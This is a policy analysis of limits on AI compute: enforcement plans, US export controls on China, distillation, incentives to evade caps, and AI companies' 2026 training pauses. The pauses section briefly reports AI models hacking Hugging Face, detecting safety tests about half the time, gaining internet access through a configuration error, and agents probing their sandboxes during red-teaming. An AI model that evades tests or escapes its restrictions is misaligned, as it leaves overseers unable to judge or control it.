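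### Stopping the factories or promising to destroy the chips

Forethought's alternative to Plan A is to ban new compute and new chip factories, then let capabilities rise slowly through better software. The overhang would stay small, and governments could allow more chips later if they changed their minds. Moving in the other direction would mean destroying data centres that companies had already paid for. For that reason, Forethought leans towards starting with the ban, although it isn't sure which approach is safer.

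Limited compute can make safety research harder. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, but those with little may turn to smaller models that reason in internal codes nobody can read. Forethought also suggests tightening security and favoring methods that work only at large scale, because better software can leak to secret projects.

Plan A lets chips accumulate but is meant to make them easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in a third country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in one such as Canada. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival government. If either side broke the deal, the other could withhold the messages and destroy the buildings without attacking its rival's home territory. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".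 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo's aim is to return the world to roughly the compute it had before the deal.

Speed is an obvious difficulty, because if an intelligence explosion takes days, inspectors have to notice it within hours. A country that cheated could also copy its model and methods elsewhere before its data centres were bombed, disable the shut-off in its chips in advance, or send troops to guard the data centres.

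Forethought worries most that a country would decide not to act when the other cheated. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here the same fear would protect the cheat, since China might leave American data centres alone to avoid losing its own. Enforcement could even leave China weaker relative to the United States. On Plan A's figures, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after both countries' data centres were destroyed and they fell back on older chips kept in storage.

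The destruction would also have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, or the cheat would soon recover. By the late 2030s in this scenario, those factories and robots make up most of the physical economy. A president would have to order the attack within days, perhaps on disputed evidence, years after a predecessor promised it. Forethought raises the possibility of having reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then trigger an attack that destroys much of the world's wealth.

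In Gan's model, the response to cheating is only to resume research, and even that threat isn't always believable. A promise to wreck one's own economy looks much less believable. Capping chip production requires no such promise, and it seems the better remedy wherever governments can find most of the existing chips.

### Ending an agreement on purpose

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for describing the destruction stalemate in detail but including no decision procedures. The omission matters because someone must eventually decide whether to raise the limit, and an overhang makes that decision riskier.

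In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how countries might decide to end a cap on training compute. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed the agreement, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. He reviewed the major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and ending it. The treaties mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

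A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but reaching it is little evidence that AI has become safe. Developers who are confident that governments won't renew the agreement can also spend the final months preparing for a surge, and Finke notes that governments might need further restrictions to prevent this. Tying the end of the agreement to progress in safety research would be more accurate, but nobody can yet define how much progress is enough.

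He therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out the conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries can't agree on them after five years, they may extend the limit by two years or let it end. Once they agree, they would raise the limit in steps.

A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a state outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so the signatories would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had a notice period of four months or less.

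Four months' notice helps against a country that leaves openly, but not against one that cheats. Based on Gan's equations, a cheating country's rivals might have very little time by the end of Finke's term. If compute kept doubling every six months for five years, the follower's catch-up time would fall to about one month.

Raising the limit in steps would also reduce the jump at a planned end to the pause, because developers with a large overhang could use only part of it in any one training run. It would not help if the agreement collapsed, and the size of the jump would then depend on how many chips factories had made during the pause.

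## Export controls on China, and limits in one country only

Nobody has tried an agreement like the ones Finke and Gan study, so the best evidence on chip limits comes from one country's restrictions on another. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The Chinese government, Chinese companies and their customers still want AI, so these controls come closest to testing whether scarce chips hold back capabilities while investment, demand and rivalry persist.

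The export controls are an imperfect test of an agreed cap. Chinese developers can learn from American developers, who keep advancing, whereas under a worldwide cap nobody would be far ahead to learn from. China's government also never promised to obey the controls and has little reason to help enforce them. Because of these differences, the controls probably understate how well a worldwide cap would work. The controls also don't reduce the world's supply of chips. When Nvidia can't sell a chip to China, another customer, usually an American one, buys it, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The controls can therefore widen the American lead over China without slowing AI development in the United States.

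### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them and supplies for supercomputers. A year later BIS changed the definition of a restricted chip, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). It dropped a test of how fast a chip exchanges data with others and added one of performance density, so that buyers couldn't get round the limit by using more small chips. The revised rules also apply to any firm whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the firm is located.

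In January 2025 BIS published the rule that comes closest so far to an official cap on chip stockpiles. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country except 18 allies. For many other countries, officials would normally approve sales up to a national cap, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes. Any single recipient could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

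Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* gives the numbers in a December 2024 draft, with a warning that they might change before publication. The draft capped each country at 507 million units of total processing performance (TPP) in 2025, rising to 1,020 million by 2027. TPP is the measure of chip speed in US export law. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the 2025 cap came to about 32,000 H100s.

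Companies that met strict security standards could build larger clusters in the capped countries, with up to 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2027. BIS meant to keep these clusters about a year behind the largest it expected anyone to build. A limit like this rises with the frontier, so it protects a lead but doesn't hold capabilities at a fixed level.

The country caps never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

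In January 2026 the United States loosened its export controls by approving sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, 80,000 Hours reports, to protect China's own chip industry. ByteDance and Alibaba still applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned all of those applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

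Renting out chips was the largest gap left in the rules. The 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether that covered selling the entity time on the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule to close this gap, which takes effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million TPP. That total, counted across linked data centres, equals about 760 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, a cluster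 of that size would take about seven weeks to perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI agreement's limit.

Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the chips are for an American company that reports them. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. It formally rescinds the 2025 country caps.

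The legal basis for the new rule is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such services, apparently because it thought it needed one. It now says its 2023 rules already prohibited the rentals.

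### What the controls did to China's chip supply

The controls have most clearly affected what China can make. The Dutch firm ASML has been unable to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, and US rules have also barred sales of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. 80,000 Hours estimates that America produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to choose figures that show the controls working, but these figures fit the other evidence.

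China has been much better at getting chips than at making them. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. This year Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI, all just under the legal limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of restricted chips. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data on hard drives in suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

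The White House has alleged that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, then probably the most capable Chinese model, on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. If so, the controls failed to stop their main target from doing the kind of training they were meant to prevent.

Enforcement makes a difference where governments attempt it. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export the chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

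Scarcity has also changed what Chinese researchers work on. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese laboratories than at American ones, "largely out of necessity". Anthropic argues that efficiency can't make up for the missing chips, because finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute. But Barnett found that about half of past innovations needed very little compute, which suggests that efficiency can make up for some of the shortfall.

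### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It measures the gap by comparing when each country's models reached the same score on an index that combines many tests.

A roughly constant lag means that Chinese capabilities have risen about as fast as American ones. On this evidence, the controls may have kept China several months behind, but they have not stopped its progress or clearly slowed it relative to the frontier. Nobody can observe how well Chinese developers would have done with all the chips they wanted.

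The index is also imprecise for individual models. The uncertainty range for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, runs from below OpenAI's o3-mini, released that January, to above GPT-5.2, released that December. Averaging over many models reduces this imprecision but doesn't remove biases that affect all of them. Epoch AI dates models by public release. ChinaTalk argues in a December 2026 analysis that this understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Correcting for this would add about two months to the lead.

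Other estimates mostly put the lag between three and nine months, but they differ on the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and described a widening gap, but notes that an independent index shows a steady one. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a narrowing gap, with leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The smallest gap is in Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

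### How a 16-fold advantage becomes seven months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated how large the gap would be if China couldn't copy. According to ChinaTalk, the estimate starts from the finding that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP concludes from the historical relationship between compute and capability that this advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.

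The conversion from compute to months can be written with the same kind of formula as the waiting time for a training limit:

lead in years = ln(compute advantage) / ln(G)

G is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply its compute to gain one year. A 16-fold advantage and a 13-month lead imply that G is about 13. The result depends heavily on G. If a year of progress at the frontier consists only of the fivefold growth in training compute, G is 5. If it also includes a tenfold efficiency gain that developers in both countries get at the same time, G is 50.

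| Compute advantage | G | Implied lead (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 21 |
| 16 | 13 | 13 |
| 16 | 50 | 8.5 |
| 5.3 | 13 | 8 |

The last row uses a different chip count, from an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis reported by Just Security. The analysis gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3. It compares whole countries rather than leading laboratories, so it doesn't contradict IFP's figure. But that ratio would account for the whole measured gap, and copying would have narrowed the gap by only about a month.

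IFP then estimates that distilling American models recovers about 6.5 months of the 13-month American lead. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That would cut the American advantage from 16-fold to fourfold, which halves the lead because the lead depends on the logarithm of the advantage, and the logarithm of 4 is half that of 16.

The evidence for the 6.5-month estimate is weak. IFP calibrated it partly on experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. In one distillation study, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A small model's gain on one subject provides little evidence of how many months distillation saves a developer near the frontier. The same article quotes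 an estimate by Saif Khan that the gap could almost double without distillation, but Khan has also written for IFP, so his estimate is not really independent.

Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves almost exactly the gap Epoch AI measures, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because distillation is only one of the ways a follower benefits. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. A Chinese laboratory can also read papers, hire people, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months, despite limited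 public information. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that the total benefit is somewhat more than 6.5 months.

The researcher Beren (2026) takes the opposite view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new reasoning model a good start, but thinks they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress and that it would continue without them. No published experiment settles this, because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how well their models would have done without American outputs.

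### What the rental rule might add

ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that about a fifth of China's AI compute comes from remote access to chips abroad. It put the share at about a third for the most advanced training, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. That third equals roughly 1.2 million H100s, about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative, and in April, using an earlier version of its model, it put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third.

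ChinaTalk measures the new rule's effect by how much later China reaches a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. It expects a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops. If that ratio held, stopping half of the rentals would delay China by five or six months.

Capabilities would fall less than compute, because Chinese developers could still copy other developers' work. At IFP's implied conversion rate between compute and time, losing a third of its usable chips tomorrow would set a developer back about two months.

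The largest unknown in the model is how much the rule will stop. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, with no stated criteria. The exemption for recommender systems could be wide. The operator of the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, and only BIS can decide which of ByteDance's work counts as recommending videos. Chips also reach Chinese firms through intermediaries that look harmless. The rule did not cover data centres inside the United States when it came out, although ChinaTalk expected BIS to clarify this.

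The first reports suggest some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly delayed a release because it has less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity. A few weeks is too short to see much effect in the models themselves.

Even supporters of strict controls expect them to gain only limited time. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote that a lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic even with extremely aggressive controls, as Fortune (2025) reported.

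### If the United States slowed down alone

A limit that applied only in the United States would do the reverse of export controls, holding back the leader while the follower carried on. Epoch AI measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which the blogger scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The time China would need to reach the leader's present position is a different, forward-looking gap, and estimating it means guessing at future compute, talent and help from AI.

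The AI Futures Project expects China to need a year to catch up with the United States if American AI development halted, and Gan's model uses the same figure. The group doesn't explain how it reached this estimate, but IFP's figures allow a rough check. If Chinese developers kept up their recent pace, they would match the halted frontier in about seven months. If they could rely only on their own compute, which IFP estimates would leave them 13 months behind, they would need about 13 months. They could still learn from existing American models, so the true figure probably lies in between, and a year looks plausible but towards the slow end.

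Most proposals fall well short of a halt. Because the American lead depends on the logarithm of compute, halving American laboratories' compute would shorten it by a little over three months at IFP's conversion rate. Cutting their compute to a quarter would shorten it by 6.5 months, about the entire measured gap, though Chinese developers would also have weaker models to copy. ChinaTalk's December analysis concludes by similar reasoning that American limits on compute, or on AI R&D automation, would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

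That conclusion holds better for a single cut than for a fixed cap, because under a cap America's lead would shrink every year as Chinese compute grew. If China's compute doubled annually while America's stayed the same, the 16-fold advantage would disappear in four years.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes companies wait longer before releasing new models. If copying saves Chinese developers about six months, a six-month delay would deprive them of about six months of new material to copy, and the balance between the countries might hardly change. American companies would continue training and could use the unreleased models for their own research, so a release delay does not restrain capabilities at the frontier, and it would not stop anyone from stealing the weights.

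The argument that China would slow down with the United States depends on China continuing to copy American models, which American companies are trying to prevent. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. The code a model writes and the actions it takes with tools often remain visible, and Chinese developers can train on those. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, but a later American pause would slow China less, because Chinese developers would already have learned to manage without American outputs.

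### The objection that restraint hands over the lead

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has argued that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". He also took the success of Kimi K3 as evidence that the country must not slow AI with excessive regulation.

This objection is strong against a long halt by one country. The AI Futures Project, which favours slowing down, thinks that domestic limits can gain at most a year or so unless China also regulates. The objection is weaker against ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their cost is too small to matter compared with America's tenfold advantage in compute, which it estimates is worth a lead of one to two years.

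For limits in between, much depends on whether the United States could speed up again in time. The AI Futures Project assumes it could if Chinese dominance seemed close. American officials would first have to notice that it was close. They can test downloadable Chinese models, but Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private. Restarting would also take time, and in Gan's model this delay made the agreement end sooner.

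Developing AI at full speed doesn't guarantee the United States a lead either. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so China might steal a very powerful model soon after an American company built it. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when the lead matters most.

Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the closeness of the race. It argues that when two countries are nearly level, companies test models less before release and governments hesitate to regulate, so the United States should widen its lead first. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to extend the lead to buy time for managing risks, though they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing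 down outweigh the harms. A wider lead would let the United States slow down without falling behind, but it reduces risk only if the country uses the extra time to manage it. Export controls on China do not stop American companies from racing one another.

If America halted AI development, China may also find it easier to catch up than to go further. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that distilling Claude would at best let them keep closing the gap, and that they would struggle to surpass the original. He banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. If Chinese developers share his view, some are already preparing to work without a leader to follow, and an American halt would give the rest a reason to do the same.

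## How investment, demand and rivalry act on a limit

Chinese companies work hard to get around American export controls because extra compute, or a substitute for it, is worth far more to them than it costs. Any company under a limit would have some reason to do the same. The strength of that reason depends on what its customers will pay, what its investors expect and what its rivals are doing.

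### The reward for getting round a limit

A company normally keeps buying compute until the last unit earns no more than it costs. A limit that stops the company earlier leaves a gap between what one more unit would earn and what it would cost. Economists call this gap the shadow price of the limit, and it measures the reward for getting round it:

reward = value of one more unit − cost of one more unit

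All the numbers in the following example are invented. A unit of compute is the use of 1,000 H100s for a year and costs $10 million. A developer's first unit earns $50 million, and each further unit earns $0.4 million less, because the developer does its most profitable work first. If it already has q units, one more is worth, in millions of dollars:

v(q) = 50 − 0.4 × q

Without a limit, the developer would buy 100 units, at which point another would earn only the $10 million it costs. If a government caps the developer's holdings at 50 units, one more would earn $30 million, so the reward for obtaining it is $20 million. That reward falls steadily to zero as holdings approach 100 units, so the 50 missing units would together earn $500 million a year after costs.

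The table shows what happens if customers become willing to pay twice as much, or half as much, for the work each unit does.

| Demand | Value of one more unit ($ million) | Reward for obtaining it ($ million) | Yearly gain if the limit disappeared ($ million) | Yearly value of a 10% efficiency gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 15 | 5 | 63 | 73 |
| As first assumed | 30 | 20 | 500 | 145 |
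| Double | 60 | 50 | 1,563 | 290 |

When demand doubles, the reward rises from $20 million to $50 million, because the developer earns twice as much from the unit but still pays the same for it. The reward would grow more slowly if chip prices rose too. When demand halves, the reward falls by three-quarters. At a third of the original demand, the developer wouldn't want more than 50 units, so nobody would need to enforce the limit. A cap that is easy to enforce in a slump can therefore become very hard to enforce in a boom.

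A developer can pursue this reward in several ways, including efficiency research. A method that gets 10% more work out of every chip is worth $145 million a year to the capped developer. Without the cap, it would be worth only about $92 million, even though the developer would have twice as many chips, because a developer that can buy more compute has less need to save it. A much stricter cap can also shrink the incentive. At 20 units, the same method would be worth about $83 million, because the developer would have so few chips to use it on.

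The developer could also move to a country without the limit. If chips there cost $18 million a unit, including the cost of moving staff and data, it would move at the original level of demand but not at half that level.

A developer could also cheat. If inspectors have a 25% chance of finding a hidden unit, the fine has to be at least $80 million to cancel out a $20 million reward, and $200 million if demand doubles. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, an economics working paper, models a firm that can pay to redesign its violation after a regulator punishes it, so that the regulator must detect it again. In the model, AI-assisted monitoring stops this cycle only if the regulator invests more than a certain amount. Below that amount, extra monitoring may only give the regulator more work. The model covers regulated firms in general, but it would apply well to a developer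 that splits up a training run after inspectors object to it.

Finally, the developer could spend up to $500 million a year lobbying to remove the cap and still come out ahead.

In the last two columns of the table, halving demand cuts the gain from removing the limit to an eighth but only halves the value of efficiency research. A slump in demand would therefore reduce cheating and lobbying more than it would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens a training limit.

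### What rivals and investors add

Rivalry complicates the lobbying, because companies can want a limit on everyone while each wants to escape it. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that $18 million of the $30 million in revenue from one more unit comes from customers who switch from a competitor. A developer that alone obtains a unit makes $20 million after $10 million in costs. If every developer obtains one, they can't all win each other's customers, so each earns only the other $12 million and makes $2 million after costs. A limit that everyone obeyed would therefore cost each developer only $2 million in profit, but a developer that broke it alone would gain $20 million.

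Rodriguez (2026) describes the same problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. No company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer. She expects this pressure to grow as AI models do more of the research, because a company that paused for a month would then fall behind its rivals by more than a month's progress.

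Whether the industry wants a limit depends partly on how much of the $30 million comes from rivals' customers rather than new ones. If only $5 million came from rivals' customers, each developer would still make $15 million when all of them obtained the extra unit, and the whole industry would want the limit gone. An agreement between companies can remove the reward for taking each other's customers, but not the reward for serving customers who want more AI.

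Investors affect the other half of the formula, the cost. A company like Anthropic has already committed to paying for its chips, so using them adds only the cost of electricity and staff. If that is $2 million a unit instead of $10 million, the reward for breaking a training limit with those chips rises from $20 million to $28 million. Investors also bought shares expecting growth. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School points out that Anthropic wants shareholders' money for building more autonomous AI ahead of its rivals, even though it admits that its safety work might not keep up.

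### RAND's model of who wants a dangerous capability

So far the example has one developer and a fixed technology. Sytsma (2026) asks how the problem grows when the technology gets cheaper, in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, which the research organisation RAND published in August. The framework concerns keeping a dangerous capability away from people who can't be trusted with it after someone else has built it.

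The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. The second is that each actor, whether a company, a state or a criminal group, compares the capability's value to itself with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having. The authorities are willing to tolerate only some of them, so the number they must keep out grows even if policy never changes.

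An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose ten actors would pay $1 billion for a capability, 100 would pay $100 million and 1,000 would pay $10 million. If the capability costs $1 billion today and the cost falls tenfold a year, the number of actors willing to pay for it grows tenfold a year. A government that accepts the first ten must keep out 90 others after one year and 990 after two.

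Export controls and rules on cloud access make the capability more expensive to acquire. Sytsma finds that this mainly deters actors who were already close to giving up. In the example, tripling the cost from $100 million to $300 million deters a group that values the capability at $150 million but not a state that values it at $5 billion. The deterrence also wears off, and how long it lasts follows the same logarithmic formula as for a training limit. Tripling the cost delays acquisition by a year if costs fall threefold a year, but by less than six months if they fall tenfold.

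Sytsma doesn't think such a regime must fail, though. Governments can gain more time by choosing enforcement whose cost grows slowly with the number of actors. If watching each excluded actor costs $1 million a year, a $100 million budget runs out after about a year in the example. If the cost in millions grew only with the square root of the number of actors, perhaps because inspectors could watch a few suppliers instead of every buyer, the same budget would last about three years. This is a good argument for tracking chips at the factory, but it weakens once people can do the same work with chips they already own.

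Sytsma would use the time to secure the other things a person needs to cause harm with an AI capability. For a biological weapon, that might mean laboratory materials, which could stay scarce long after the models are widely available. The advice fits misuse by outsiders much better than it fits a developer losing control of its own model, because that model may be able to cause harm without anything scarce.

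The framework is a stylised model rather than a forecast, and covers only capabilities that somebody has already demonstrated. The largest developers, which have the most compute and the most to gain, aren't close to giving up, so raising their costs modestly would hardly deter them.

### What AI companies did in 2026

Companies sometimes slowed down voluntarily in 2026, which is surprising if the reward for moving fast is so large. Evidence from the start of the year, though, supported those who doubted they would.

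Anthropic's original safety policy set levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If its safety measures fell behind, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

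Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argues in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That is true, but it also means the old pledge was weakest when keeping it would have required the greatest sacrifice. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI adopted a similar escape clause in 2025, which lets it relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

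Anthropic was already holding back a finished model, Mythos, when it dropped the pledge. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that the company held the model for four months and turned away customers controlled from China. The hold ran from February to June and probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in Amodei's words, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A company gives up sales when it delays a release like this, but Anthropic still had the model.

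OpenAI paused some of its training but kept working towards the launch of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. In July its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the company had also found that Astra was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and that it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. It began giving Astra to customers on 3 September. Rodriguez says outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, partly because Astra detected their tests about half the time.

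A second pause followed that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and restarted both on 1 October. It kept running some AI agents, and according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), teams of them tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws that the company then fixed. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

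Anthropic's latest delay comes earlier in development. The company has postponed pre-training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will use the time to better protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as their developers intend.

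Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that along with the delay, Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. It is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, having already moved dozens. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

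Much other work continued. Amodei acknowledges, in a note reported in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), that smaller research projects went on and will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay probably left few chips idle, since pre-training now seems to take only a small share of the leading companies' compute. But later training builds on the pre-trained model, so the delay could set Anthropic back more than that share suggests.

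Outsiders can't easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original date and won't see training begin. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

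Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. A major index provider was adding the stock that day and index funds had to buy it, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. At most, the price gives no sign that they thought it would cost the company much.

These cases show that companies can hold back under commercial pressure, but they suggest that the pressure keeps restraint short and narrow. The training pauses lasted from 11 days to about six weeks, and even the Mythos hold lasted about as long as the usual gap of a few months between American developers. Each company decided when to restart. Anthropic removed the one commitment that might have required an open-ended pause.

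Much of the work during these pauses also served the companies' own interests. A developer whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable asset to a competitor, and a developer whose agents break into other organisations' computers can expect lawsuits. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence that a company would give up a profitable model for the sake of others.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants a law that would slow the whole industry. Replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. If he is right, the pauses of 2026 would need to be at least twenty times longer, and no single company or country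 could sustain a pause that long.

### Battleships and cruisers

Governments have agreed on limits that lasted much longer than six weeks. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). After scrapping and replacement, the United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

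This part of the treaty held for a decade. Apart from two British battleships that the treaty allowed, none of the five countries began building a capital ship until December 1932, when France did so with the treaty's permission.

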